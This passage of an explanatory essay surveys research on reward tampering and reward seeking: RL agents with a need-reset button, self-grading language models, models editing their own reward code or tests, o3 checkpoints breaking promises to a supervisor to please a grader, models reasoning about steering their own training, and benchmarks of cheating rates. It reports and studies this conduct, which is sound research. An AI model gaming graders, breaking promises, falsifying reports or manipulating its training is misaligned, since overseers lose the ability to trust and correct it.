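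Metoyer's agents moved around a small grid. To solve it, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, for a reward of up to 1. Each agent also had three "needs": to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little at every step and fell when the agent did the matching thing. Squaring the needs and adding them up gives the agent's drive, D, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent gained as much reward as D had fallen, or lost as much as it had risen. Over three steps, for example, the rewards add up to:

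(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

The middle terms cancel for any number of steps. D cannot fall below zero, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 by relieving its needs.

Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it tampers with an input to the reward function, because the needs fall without the agent doing anything to satisfy them. A press at the start earns the full 0.75. The agent then loses reward as the needs grow back, and a later press only recovers that loss. An agent that presses once and reaches the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest route, earns 0.75 from the press and about 0.98 from the goal, minus a small amount for the needs that have grown back. A second press just before the goal can recover that amount. The best policy therefore presses once or twice and still solves the task. In all 200 layouts Metoyer checked,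 some route to the goal earned more than 0.75.

The agents did not find this policy. Across four settings, they solved the task in 71 of 80 runs when the button was absent but in only 2 of 80 when it was present. On a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none with it. In one setting, Metoyer also penalized the agents for each press.

| Reward and button | Runs that solved the task |
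|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no button | 20 of 20 |
| Free button | 1 of 20 |
| Button costing 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 |
| Button costing 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 |
| Button costing 1 per press | 20 of 20 |

Having needs helped agents learn if they could satisfy those needs only by acting in the world. Agents that could satisfy their needs just by pressing a button did worse than agents with no needs.

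The agents acted almost at random instead of pressing compulsively like Olds's rats. When their needs grew slowly, they pressed on only 6 to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. They still typically collected 93 to 96% of the maximum relief. Metoyer suggests that the agents learned little because relief came so easily, though the paper does not test this. An agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low without any learning. Changing its behaviour brings little more relief, and it reaches the goal too rarely to learn much from doing so.

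The effect of the penalty for pressing fits this account. In the setting with penalties, each need grew by 1/160 per step. If an agent presses every seventh step, each press recovers only about 3 × (7/160)², or 0.006. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent loses a net 0.004 per press, probably too little to change its behaviour much. With a penalty of 0.1, it loses 0.094, so training should strongly discourage pressing. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would solve the task at that penalty.

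These agents tampered, but they earned less than half as much reward as the best routes to the goal would have given them. Nobody could have predicted this from what a perfect reward-maximiser would do, because a perfect reward-maximiser would solve the task. The result may also depend on the learning method, since Metoyer used only one, with mostly the same settings throughout.

Some agents without a button developed a different problem: they repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. Each pick-up relieved one need while the other two stayed high. This happened in 18 of 20 runs at one of the faster growth rates. When Metoyer replayed nine such agents from an even faster setting, every episode in which they failed the task ended with a negative total reward. This is only a reinforced habit, because each pick-up was rewarded but the behavior left the agent worse off overall. It did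 not persist in the second task.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested their proof's prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models did single-digit arithmetic, judged whether film reviews were positive, or summarised news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the third, it gave no grade, and its reward again came from outside.

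When Llama's reward for writing summaries was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn a task and exaggerate its grade at the same time.

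Models whose grade was ignored also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Part of the 0.55 may come from the measure, which compares a summary's wording with a reference text and can give a decent summary a low score.

This is the simplest form of tampering, like the girl putting stars on her own chart. But it does not show that the models were seeking reward. The grade they produced was the reward they received, so reinforcement would favour high grades even in a model with no idea what a reward was.

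### From cheating on tasks to tampering with reward

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the score, beginning with flattering the user. In rare cases, some of the models then altered the code that computed their own reward, although training had never rewarded them for that. The researchers had designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, but a fixed habit would not explain why the models moved from exploits they had practised to one they had not. The result does not decide between Turner and his critics, because the earlier tasks had already rewarded attention to the score.

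Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with coding tasks closer to those companies use in training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also behaved worse in situations unrelated to coding. Telling a model during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced this wider bad behaviour, but later work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that such fixes can leave some of it in place. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 with a similar result. The models had learned more than how to cheat on particular coding tasks, but their behaviour elsewhere does not by itself show that they were seeking a grader's approval.

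### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that aims to do what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two motives by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and at OpenAI.

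The researchers trained the models further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers in which the grader had a certain preference. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and never showed a model acting on that preference, so that the models could not copy the behaviour. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preference in the prompt because capable models may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the statement as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

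A single belief would not have been enough. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain style of code and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the result as:

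grader gap = rate when the grader prefers a behaviour − rate when the other party prefers it

Suppose a model writes a certain kind of loop 70% of the time when the grader prefers it and users don't, and 30% of the time when users prefer it and the grader doesn't. The grader gap is 40 percentage points. A model with a fixed habit would write the loop equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero.

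The main experiment used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved partway through training. This training run aimed only to improve the model's abilities. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they show what reinforcement learning can produce rather than how the released o3 behaved.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using that tool. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

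| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it less honest, but the opposite belief made it far more honest, even though OpenAI's leadership now wanted the task finished. A mere habit of breaking promises would not have disappeared when the model learned something new about the grader. This is the strongest evidence so far that training can make a model seek a grader's approval. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to regulators, the late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one.

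The researchers also measured the gap in 14 tests using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. From the early checkpoints to the late ones, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The models' choices changed much less when two of the other parties disagreed, so training had not simply made them more responsive to anything they read.

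To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please either the grader, the user or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

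A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass software tests by any means, and that had learned to edit the tests. For one choice of coding style, the average grader gap after this training rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them. Redwood's researchers had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b talked about reward more than Kimi K2.5 did and learned to seek it faster.

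The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The extra training could have changed the models in ways the researchers did not look for. The method also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. The models did what they believed the grader rewarded and did not alter the grader, so none of this was reward tampering.

The checkpoints sometimes stated their reasons. A user asked one of them for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but acted to please one in 39 to 42%, so reading a model's reasoning may miss some cases. When Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation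 of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is causal evidence that the representation affected behaviour in a much newer model, but it does not show whether Fable 5 would follow the grader or its developers if they disagreed.

### Models that reason about how training will change them

Models' reasoning about graders can become hard to interpret. By the end of training focused on abilities, OpenAI researchers sometimes could not tell whether a model thought it was being tested. Some models have also considered how their answers would affect future versions of themselves.

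In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. The prompts did not mention training or future models. Højmark and Newman think this reasoning probably grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out what the grader wanted, but that is a guess from reading transcripts.

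OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes asked the company to leave its answers out of training or to give them a negative reward. In other cases the model considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

Such reasoning is more like the mother's refusal of heroin than the rat's lever-pressing. A model that asks for a negative reward gives up reward to influence what it becomes, much like Mallen's influence-seeker. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared, but a schemer could protect bad goals in the same way. These examples do not show how often such reasoning determines what a model does.

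### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, is the best recent comparison of cheating rates. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA reports most of the rates below.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
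| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates cover reward hacking in general, not just tampering with the scorer. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent reaches a goal in a self-defeating way or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using. That was careless and harmful, but the agent may not have been thinking about a grader.

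The differences between models show that making models more capable does not inevitably make them cheat often. However, a low cheating rate is less reassuring if a model recognises the test, because a model that seeks approval would then have a reason to behave well.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated on hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked.

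Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether instructions could stop models from cheating. He gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. With no instruction about cheating, 37% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

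The large drop shows that much of the cheating was not a fixed habit. But the strictest prompt included both what the user wanted and what the grader would penalise, and either could have changed the models' behaviour. To find out which did, researchers would have to test cases where what the user wants conflicts with what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did.
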